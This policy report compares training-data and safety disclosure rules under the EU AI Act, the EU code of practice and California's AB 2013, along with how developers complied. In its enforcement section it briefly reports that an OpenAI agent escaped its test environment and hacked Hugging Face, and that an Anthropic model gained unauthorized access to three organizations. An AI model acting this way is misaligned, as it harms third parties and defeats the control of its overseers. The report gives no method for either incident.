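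In *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), the think tank Open Future made a detailed proposal for fuller disclosure, including precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. It pointed out that OpenAI had published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. Open Future later assessed the official form in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. The Commission had adopted much of the group's framework, including its categories of data and its range of legitimate interests, from copyright to academic freedom. But it had replaced the precise figures with broad ranges, and Open Future considered much of the detail "watered down".

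Rights holders wanted information they could use to enforce their rights. In March 2025 major copyright holders said that a draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice offered them "no meaningful assistance", as Fortune (2025) reported. Days earlier, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act complained that the same draft weakened the tests for systemic risk. Supporters of both kinds of disclosure therefore objected to the draft, and neither complaint suggests that one side lost because the other gained.

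Developers argued mainly that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and the Commission partly agreed. The Act's preamble requires the summary to take account of trade secrets. The Commission chose to require specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and to let companies keep their exact mix of data and curation methods confidential. The form therefore requires the most detail about public datasets, which are not secret, and the least about licensed data.

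This compromise is weakest on licensed data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises rights holders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", but for licensed data the form requires only a yes or no and the type of content. The Commission's reason is that the rights holders are parties to the license and already know about it. A publisher that signs a deal does know about it, but its authors may not, and other publishers would like to know who is getting paid before they negotiate their own terms.

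Developers might also object to the cost. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *How to train your GPAI model*, thought that many leading developers would already have much of the information requested in the preliminary version of the form. The Commission still made allowances for older models, small companies and details that are impractical to obtain.

The outcome is better evidence about the Commission than about either group of advocates. Open Future asked for exact figures, did not get them and continued to object. The available record contains no sign that it or any rights holder offered to accept less data disclosure in exchange for more safety testing.

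### What developers have published

Compliance began slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* noted that Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, had already published its forms while leading commercial developers lagged. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries.

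Some companies described their data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lists broad categories such as data Google acquires "in the course of its business operations". Open Future argued that this list did not meet even the reduced standard of the official form.

Many developers published their summaries shortly before the AI Office gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. The prospect of fines seems to have led to more summaries in a few weeks than the legal duty alone had in a year. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin that tracks the summaries, had found 39 by 7 August. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*,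 listed 80 by early December.

The lab grades each summary for transparency (roughly, whether the information is there) and for usefulness to people such as rights holders. It had graded 64 of the 80 by early December. The table compares its results for three large developers.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 |
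| Transparency grade | C+ | C+ | C |
| Usefulness grade | D+ | C | D+ |
| Models for which the lab could not find a required summary | 4 | 14 | 6 |

The three companies organize their summaries differently. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes Google for using a single summary for broad families of models that it had trained in different ways. Anthropic publishes a separate summary for each model in a family, and these often reveal important differences. OpenAI's summaries were hard to find because it linked them from a general help page about the Act instead of placing them with each model's other documents.

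OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if their summaries would be identical, but the developer must specify which models it covers. Including unspecified future releases makes it hard to know which summary applies to a new model. The lab had the same problem with GPT-5.6, where it found a summary for the Luna version but none for Sol, and could not tell whether Luna's was meant to cover both.

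The most serious gap is the missing list of scraped websites. In August the lab reported that no developer had identified the specific sites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires the list. For example, Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but Anthropic's summary contained no information about the domains it had scraped. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but did not specify which version, so outsiders could not look up which pages it held. Mistral did not give the names of its crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

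Some of the wording was also too vague to be useful. Anthropic wrote that "some data" ran up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular method to filter illegal content, so readers do not know whether it did. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

Some developers that scored well for voluntary transparency appear not to have published summaries. IBM earned every point for data in the 2025 transparency index, and Writer ranked second overall, but the lab found no summaries for the four IBM models and two Writer models that it thought needed them. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, all much smaller than the leading American developers, received some of the highest grades. Their forms are strong evidence that the template can be completed, though these developers may have less to lose by completing it.

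The lab calls its list of 46 missing summaries preliminary, and some of the models on it may be covered by a family document or an older summary. Its grades also reflect its own method, and the AI Office could decide that a summary graded D+ for usefulness meets the law. But the absence of any domain list does not depend on the grading, and it deprives rights holders of much of what the form was supposed to give them.

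### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had a year to prepare companies before it could punish them, during which it held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with the developers of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a training summary. They may leave gaps if they cannot recover the information or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and explain those gaps.

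The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a company whose turnover exceeds €500 million. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading answers to a formal request, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The same maximum applies to failing to publish a training summary and to failing to test for systemic risk.

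The Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification law, left these duties in place, and the Commission's current text of Article 53 shows no amendment from it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the law also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

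The Omnibus did postpone disclosures that matter to harm-focused advocates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that many of the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, now start in 2027 or 2028. One of these rules requires sellers of hiring tools to give employers instructions that cover, where appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups of people. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring disclosure of demographic performance, though the information goes to the employer, not the applicant. The Omnibus also extended companies' legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, which may make it easier for them to measure differences between groups before they have to report them.

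This delay is the clearest case in the EU of one list being set back while the other was not, but it is weak evidence that one was traded for the other. The Commission proposed the Omnibus to simplify the law, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Nothing in these accounts shows that frontier-risk advocates offered to give up the high-risk rules to protect their own.

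The AI Office used its new powers to request both kinds of disclosure within the first month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It had also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions.

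*AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported days before enforcement began that the AI Office was expected to tackle priorities such as safety and security first. The office contacted at least as many companies about copyright. The security questions may still take more work, because the office can check a company's website for a missing summary but has to examine internal documents to judge whether a model is well protected.

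The AI Accountability Lab could count missing training-data summaries and pass its findings to the AI Office because the law makes the summaries public. Outsiders can't compile a similar list of inadequate weapons evaluations, because only regulators may read those documents. The AI Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which may bring in some of this information, but otherwise oversight of the confidential documents depends on the office's own staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

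Two security incidents in the summer of 2026 are the first test of that part of the system. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, says that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The companies voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent the companies formal requests.

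Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One question is whether it covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If it does not, regulators might have no right to information about some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, and Article 55 would give frontier-risk advocates less than its wording suggests.

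The Commission has not announced a fine under these rules and is still drafting the procedure. Cases could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a proposed five-year limit for imposing fines. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Under the draft, companies could see the evidence in the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

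## The EU code of practice and the companies that signed only part of it

The AI Act requires developers to document their models, respect copyright and control systemic risk, but it doesn't specify much of what this involves in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote its three chapters, and the European Commission published them on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company may sign one chapter without the others. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It seems that xAI would rather disclose its safety tests than its training data, but this depends on what each chapter requires.

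### What a signatory gains

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it proved compliance another way. However, Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text maintained by one of the thirteen experts, includes a clause stating that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must find its own way to show that it meets them.

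The code has three chapters because the Act imposes separate duties on different sets of companies. The Transparency chapter covers the documentation duties in Article 53, and the Copyright chapter covers that article's requirement for a copyright policy. Both are open to every developer of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Two experts wrote each of the first two chapters. Nine others wrote the third, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about catastrophic risk. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would need it.

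No chapter covers the public summary of training content, which every developer has to publish whether or not it signs the code.

### What each chapter requires companies to disclose

| Chapter | Main documents | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A form describing the model, its training data, computing power and energy use | The AI Office and national authorities, on request; companies that build on the model receive some items automatically |
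| Copyright | A copyright policy | No reader named; the code encourages developers to publish a summary |
| Copyright | Information about web crawlers and how they handle opt-outs | Anyone |
| Safety and Security | A safety framework, and a "Model Report" for each model | The AI Office; the public may get summaries |
| Safety and Security | Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

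*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form that marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. This division largely follows the Act's annexes. Most details of the training data are only for the AI Office and national authorities, which must request them, give a legal basis and ask only for what is strictly necessary. The AI Office can get the amount of data to two significant figures, and national authorities can get it to one.

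The form gives harm-focused advocates little they can use directly, because its contents are confidential. Like the public summary, it has no questions about data workers' pay or how the finished model performs across demographic groups, though a developer might mention its workers when describing how it annotated the data.

The Copyright chapter is mostly about conduct. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls, to keep their crawlers away from sites that EU courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers, and to obey machine-readable opt-outs. They also promise to use technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training content. They must write their copyright policy in a single document but need not publish it. They must publish information about their crawlers, but an author cannot learn from it whether a company has already copied her books.

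The Safety and Security chapter requires far more writing. A company's framework must set measurable levels of danger, explain what safeguards each level would require, and estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

The Model Report applies the framework to a particular model. In it, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company must also explain how it ran and scored the tests and how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim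 version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

This is close to what frontier-risk advocates ask for, except that the reader is a regulator. The report also discloses some information about training data, because it must describe in general terms how the company developed the model, "including its training method and data". The company must also give outside testers relevant training data where the test calls for it. The chapter mentions keeping test questions out of the training data as one way to show that an evaluation is sound.

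### When the public gets a summary

A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company first judges whether publication is necessary, although the AI Office could disagree. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but the company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

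The code also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, a model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the company must have no reason to expect materially greater risk. A developer that releases a smaller, weaker version of an existing model could therefore publish nothing about the new version's safety. The framework itself is exempt only if all the company's models qualify.

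A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. The chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the Act itself covers a model that escapes during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted wording that seems to include that case, though a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

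In an open letter, three AI policy organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have called for full enforcement of the code (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

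### What changed between the drafts

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows how some disclosures changed in the last round.

| Subject | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Data that someone else crawled | The developer makes reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed opt-outs | No such measure |
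| The developer's own crawlers | The developer takes reasonable measures to inform rights holders, for example by publishing the information | The developer must publish the information and offer automatic updates |
| Systemic risk | A separate commitment to publish information "relevant to the public understanding" of the risks, where necessary to assess and reduce them | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
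| Employees who warn the authorities | A commitment not to retaliate against them | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture |

The third draft would have required developers who used an archive such as Common Crawl to look into whether its crawler followed robots.txt, the file in which website owners say what crawlers may copy. This would have mattered to a photographer whose pages reach a model through Common Crawl, although developers would not have had to check each work or publish what they found. The final code drops the requirement and merely notes that copyright law still applies to material that third parties have scraped.

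Most of the other changes to the Copyright chapter favored rights holders. The third draft called for "reasonable efforts" to avoid pirate sites and "best efforts" to follow other opt-out standards, and the final version removed both qualifications. Companies must now act on rights holders' complaints within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

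Some of the weakening on systemic risk came earlier. The second draft had required danger levels on a scale that was "fixed and comparable" across companies, which would have helped outsiders compare developers' frameworks. The third draft removed this requirement because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define their own levels. The experts also narrowed what companies must forecast from levels of risk to dangerous capabilities, after respondents argued that capabilities are easier to predict than outcomes such as economic damage.

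The drafts attribute such changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming who gave it. The experts received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, and held separate workshops for AI developers. It is therefore uncertain who was responsible for any particular change, and the best available clues are the public reactions to the final text.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, collected several of these reactions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, said the safety measures had been streamlined but the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. This fits the changes in the text and suggests that rights holders, who had criticized the March draft, won some concessions in the final round.

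Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected to the weaker safety provisions. They said the Commission had allowed public transparency elements to be removed at the last minute, and complained that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. One of them, Brando Benifei, said developers had "obtained important concessions". If the lawmakers are right, companies had an advantage in the last round, but their account does not establish which company asked for which deletion.

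Rights holders lost the check on third-party data but gained stronger rules on crawlers and complaints, while frontier-risk advocates kept detailed reports to the regulator but lost some public disclosure. These changes do not look like a trade between the two groups. IAPP reported that civil society groups and safety advocates had both accused the drafters of deferring too much to technology companies.

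### Whether discrimination is a systemic risk

The first draft required signatories to base their risk assessments on a list that included large-scale discrimination, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. By the third draft, the experts had divided systemic risks into two groups. Companies had to set measurable danger levels for a selected group of risks and could choose whether to set them for the others. The experts said respondents had indicated that such levels might not suit every risk.

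The final code requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behavior or beliefs. Discrimination is now among the examples that companies must consider when they look for additional risks, along with privacy, the environment and democratic processes. A company can consider discrimination and still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

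The disagreement is over whether discrimination meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A simple hiring tool can discriminate as easily as a frontier model, which suggests that discrimination fails this test and belongs under other laws. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights and a model's reach. If thousands of employers use tools built on the same model, a bias in that model could affect far more applicants than one employer's prejudice. Supporters of including discrimination can argue that only the most capable models are likely to be used so widely.

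The nine people who wrote the safety chapter favored a narrow reading. In a statement accompanying the final text, they called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition and asked the Commission to make clear that Article 55 covers only risks specific to the frontier. They said they had designed the chapter for a handful of companies and were concerned that hundreds of models would soon exceed the Act's computing threshold. They did not mention discrimination in that argument or offer to give it up in return for stronger safety rules, but a narrow reading would make it easier for developers to exclude discrimination.

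The lawmakers took the other side, at least in general terms, arguing in a letter that the code narrowed the Act's scope. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, posted the letter on LinkedIn. Benifei separately said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final draft. One of these may be the rule on serious incidents. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, the company must report it within 15 days. A developer that never tested for discrimination as a systemic risk could still have to report a serious case after people had been harmed.

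### Who signed, and why

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. It had listed 28 in April. Eight small firms had since left the list and one had joined, but the large developers were the same. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. xAI appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission notes that xAI must show by other adequate means that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright.

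xAI announced its decision in July 2025. The statement, which Shah reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, said that the company "supports AI safety". It described other parts of the Act and the code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as an "over-reach".

Meta refused to sign any of the code's three chapters. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Jackson (2025) reported in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*. Kaplan also endorsed the concerns of more than 40 businesses that had asked the EU to delay the rules. He objected to the code as a whole, without distinguishing data from safety. Companies may also resist the code because its specific instructions for compliance and audit structures could conflict with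 how they already assign responsibility, according to *EU AI Act* by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Google signed despite objections similar to xAI's. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Anthropic was more positive, saying the code advanced the transparency, safety and accountability it had long supported. OpenAI also signed the whole code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, as enforcement approached in July 2026, the company set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the code.

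### Whether xAI found safety disclosure cheaper

xAI's choices suggest that it objected to the subject of the disclosures more than the amount. The chapter it accepted requires the longest and most revealing reports in the code, including test results and plans for future models. It rejected the two chapters that deal with data and copyright, and criticized the copyright provisions in particular.

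xAI avoided very little disclosure by refusing the transparency and copyright chapters. The AI Act already requires it to give the authorities most of the information on the Transparency form and to publish a summary of its training content, which it has since done for Grok. By not signing, xAI avoided procedures specific to the code, such as the 14-day deadline for answering questions from companies that build on its models and the promise to publish information about its crawlers. It still has to show that it meets the underlying duties, and may have to do so without the legal certainty that signatories have.

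The Copyright chapter's rules of conduct are a more likely reason for the refusal. A company could be willing to describe its data but still object to following every recognized opt-out or installing filters against infringing output, because these measures could limit the data available for future models and make the product more expensive to run. xAI complained about copyright provisions in its statement but did not mention disclosure, so this explanation fits the statement at least as well.

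Legal liability may also have been a factor. The code does not change copyright law, but a signatory makes specific promises about how it crawls the web, and a rights holder could use a broken promise as evidence of bad practice. Liability cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic signed the Copyright chapter after Reddit had sued it over scraping. Companies may judge the same legal risk differently, or some may find it easier to bring their crawling practices into compliance.

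The benefits of signing also differ between chapters. Article 55 requires a company to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, a duty so broad that compliance is hard to prove. An agreed method helps with this, particularly if the company has not yet built its own. The Act already lists what the documentation must contain, so a developer may see less need for help with that duty. xAI could therefore have found the safety chapter worth signing even if the reports it requires were more expensive to produce.

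xAI's voluntary behavior gives no sign that it prefers safety disclosure. In the 2025 transparency index it earned none of the points for data acquisition and none of the points for risks. The safety reports it promised the EU go to a regulator, which must keep them confidential, so signing does not show that xAI would willingly publish the same information. Its later lawsuit against California's training-data law is better evidence of its views on disclosure, because that law requires publication and does not regulate how a company collects its data.

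## California's training-data law and what companies published under it

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), usually called AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) to publish a summary of their training data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not require developers to disclose anything about dangerous capabilities. California also has no equivalent of the EU's confidential technical file, so no one outside the company receives more than the published summary.

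### What the law requires

A developer must post the summary on its website before it offers a system to Californians, free or for payment, and must update it after a substantial modification. The duty reaches back to systems released since 1 January 2022. According to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from a law firm, the summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
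2. how the datasets further the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or all are in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone
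9. how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. the period in which the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Five of these (5 to 8, and 12) are yes-or-no questions. For all twelve, the law requires only a "high-level summary", a phrase it does not define. California's attorney general had issued no guidance on it by January 2026 (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The state has no official form like the EU's.

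The topics cover training data and part of provenance, but not the other two items on the harm-focused list, demographic performance and data labor.

AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft, and systems built for national security or defense that are available only to federal bodies. It does not exempt small developers. The EU's duties begin at a certain amount of computing power, but AB 2013 has no such threshold, and the writing-assistant company QuillBot has posted answers under it, as have much larger companies. In *Does your training data include any data protected by copyright*, QuillBot says its open-source datasets "may include some protected text".

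Goodwin warns that the law could also cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's model enough to change what the model does. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, read the final amendments more narrowly, as placing the duty on a system's original developer. A small business that adapts a large model cannot be sure which reading a court would adopt.

### Who can enforce it

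AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general sue businesses for unlawful practices. The maximum civil penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation, compared with €15 million or more under the EU Act. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. If a missing summary counted as a single violation, it would cost a large developer almost nothing, but if it counted as one violation for each of a million Californian users, it could cost up to $2.5 billion.

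Private lawsuits are possible but unattractive. Shen and colleagues explain that a plaintiff must have lost money because of the failure to disclose, and can win only a court order or restitution. An author would have to show that the company's silence about copying her book cost her money, which is harder than showing that the copying itself did. She would do better to sue for copyright infringement. For developers, too, a copyright or privacy claim could cost far more than the penalty for a vague summary.

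The attorney general had not begun enforcing the law by January 2026. xAI has challenged the law as unconstitutional, but in March a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case proceeds (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

### How the bill changed in 2024

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin introduced AB 2013 on 31 January 2024 without an outside sponsor. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, had named her Legislator of the Year in 2017, but it and nearly every other major technology lobby opposed the bill, according to San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate*.

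The most important change to Irwin's bill came at its first committee hearing, in April. The bill had required developers to describe each dataset. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the staff analysis for that hearing, proposed a high-level summary of all the datasets together. It argued that even if each description was harmless alone, a competitor could combine them to infer exactly what a developer had trained on. Later amendments removed more detail.

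| Subject | Bill before the April hearing | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets |
| Amount of data | The number of data points | A general range is enough |
| Kinds of data | A definition of each category, with the format and sample values | A description of the types |
| Dates of use | First and last | First only |
| Systems covered | All AI | Generative AI |
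| Exemptions | Security | Security, aircraft, and national security or defense |

The pressure came from a business coalition that included TechNet, banks and insurers. Writing for the coalition, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers set themselves apart partly by choosing data well, and that the bill did not protect trade secrets. It also wanted an explicit ban on private lawsuits, but the committee's staff saw no need for one. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the bill and suggested changes to its text, replied to the secrecy argument at a Senate hearing. If training data is such a secret, its witness asked, why does the industry "insist on loudly announcing every single licensing deal?" The Transparency Coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor* quotes the testimony.

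All the groups that supported the bill in April still supported it in June, after the change to a summary. They included Oakland Privacy, Secure Justice and the Concept Art Association, which represents artists. They evidently preferred the weaker bill to no bill, but the committee analyses do not record anyone offering them anything else in return.

By June the California Labor Federation had joined them. It argued, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), that AI systems help decide whom to hire and how to rate employees, and that workers should know what data those systems learned from. In August the legislature narrowed the bill to generative AI. This excluded conventional hiring tools that only score or rank applicants, although a tool built on a chatbot's model might still be covered. The Federation lost much of what it had asked for, and the record does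 not show whether it agreed to the change.

The legislature also did not grant the industry coalition's request to limit the bill to high-risk systems. That limit would probably have kept hiring tools in and left many ordinary chatbots out, which is nearly the opposite of what the legislature did.

Opposition in the legislature disappeared as the bill was narrowed. The Assembly had passed the earlier version 56–8. Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk* reports that the final version passed the Senate 38–0 and the Assembly 75–0 in late August. A related bill, AB 3204, would have required organizations that train AI on personal information to register with the state's privacy agency and pay a fee, but it failed when the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it back.

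The April and June analyses list no frontier-risk group among the supporters or opponents. Those lists predate the August amendments, so such a group could have sent a letter later. Two years later, some groups concerned with severe risk, such as the Secure AI Project, were defending the law in court.

### What the companies published

OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries around the time the law took effect, and Google and xAI have also published theirs. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries. It uses the full text of OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and two accounts of Anthropic's filing, one by Goodwin and the other Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* An answer counts as specific if it gives a date or an unqualified yes or no.

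| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | General: public data, partners, users, human trainers | General: the public internet, outside providers, users, human evaluators |
| 2. Purpose | General: to help systems understand language and the world | General |
| 3. Number of data points | General: "trillions of tokens" | General: "billions of tokens" |
| 4. Types | General: text, image, audio, audiovisual | General: text, image, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
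| 5. Copyright, trademark, patent | General: some data "may be protected by copyright" | General: "may include" material that others have rights in |
| 6. Bought or licensed | General: access through partners | General: "commercial arrangements" |
| 7. Personal information | General: "may include" it | General: may be present "incidentally" |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | General: "may include" it | General: included if the web pages or acquired datasets contain it |
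| 9. Cleaning and changes | General: "a variety of techniques" | General: tools to obscure sensitive data |
| 10. Collection period | Specific: about 2018 to the present | General for most sources; left out for public data, with a pointer to system cards |
| 11. First use | Specific: 2021 | Left out |
| 12. Synthetic data | Specific: yes | Specific: yes |

Anthropic's filing is longer and explains more, including that the company collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler. OpenAI answers more of the questions about dates, though its filing is only a few short paragraphs. Those dates are less useful because the filing covers all of OpenAI's systems together, so a reader cannot tell which data went into which model.

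Google published one brief statement covering generative AI across its business, including Search, YouTube and Gemini. The statement is slightly more direct about people's data than the other two. In the passage Shen and colleagues quote, it says that some datasets do include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", though the "and/or" leaves unclear whether the answer applies to topic 7, topic 8 or both. Google also says only that its datasets "may include" material protected by intellectual property law. Johnston describes xAI's filing as about as vague as OpenAI's.

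No one has graded the California filings as systematically as the AI Accountability Lab graded the EU summaries. The closest equivalents are Shen and colleagues' comparison of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic filings, and Johnston's check of Anthropic's filing against the statute. Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, thinks Anthropic has probably broken the law as well as ignored its spirit. Anthropic's filing omits the data collection period, and Johnston looked for it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 but did not find it.

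He also thinks "billions of tokens" is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. That figure is harsh because it takes "billions" to mean one billion, but the phrase is hard to defend on any reading. "Billions" normally means less than a trillion, and Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens.

Some of his other objections are less certain. He asks why Anthropic lists no audio data when Claude has a voice mode, but the company's page for Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats dictation as text input, so the models may never have trained on sound. He also notes that the filing does not mention scanned books, although Anthropic hired someone in 2024 to acquire books for scanning. Anthropic's separate *Model training notice* does mention physical texts among its third-party datasets. His point about pirated books is stronger. Litigation had revealed that Anthropic downloaded them from collections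 such as LibGen, and a reader would not guess this from a statement that the data "may include" material covered by other people's rights.

### Looking for one drawing

Suppose an illustrator posted a drawing on her website in 2021 and wants to know whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained on it.

She learns from OpenAI's filing that the company uses publicly available data, that its datasets contain images and that some of the data may be under copyright. Collection began in about 2018 and continues, so the dates do not rule out her drawing or anything else posted since then. The filing does not name any website or dataset she could look up. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for more, but these are unlikely to help, given the company's low score for data acquisition in the 2025 transparency index.

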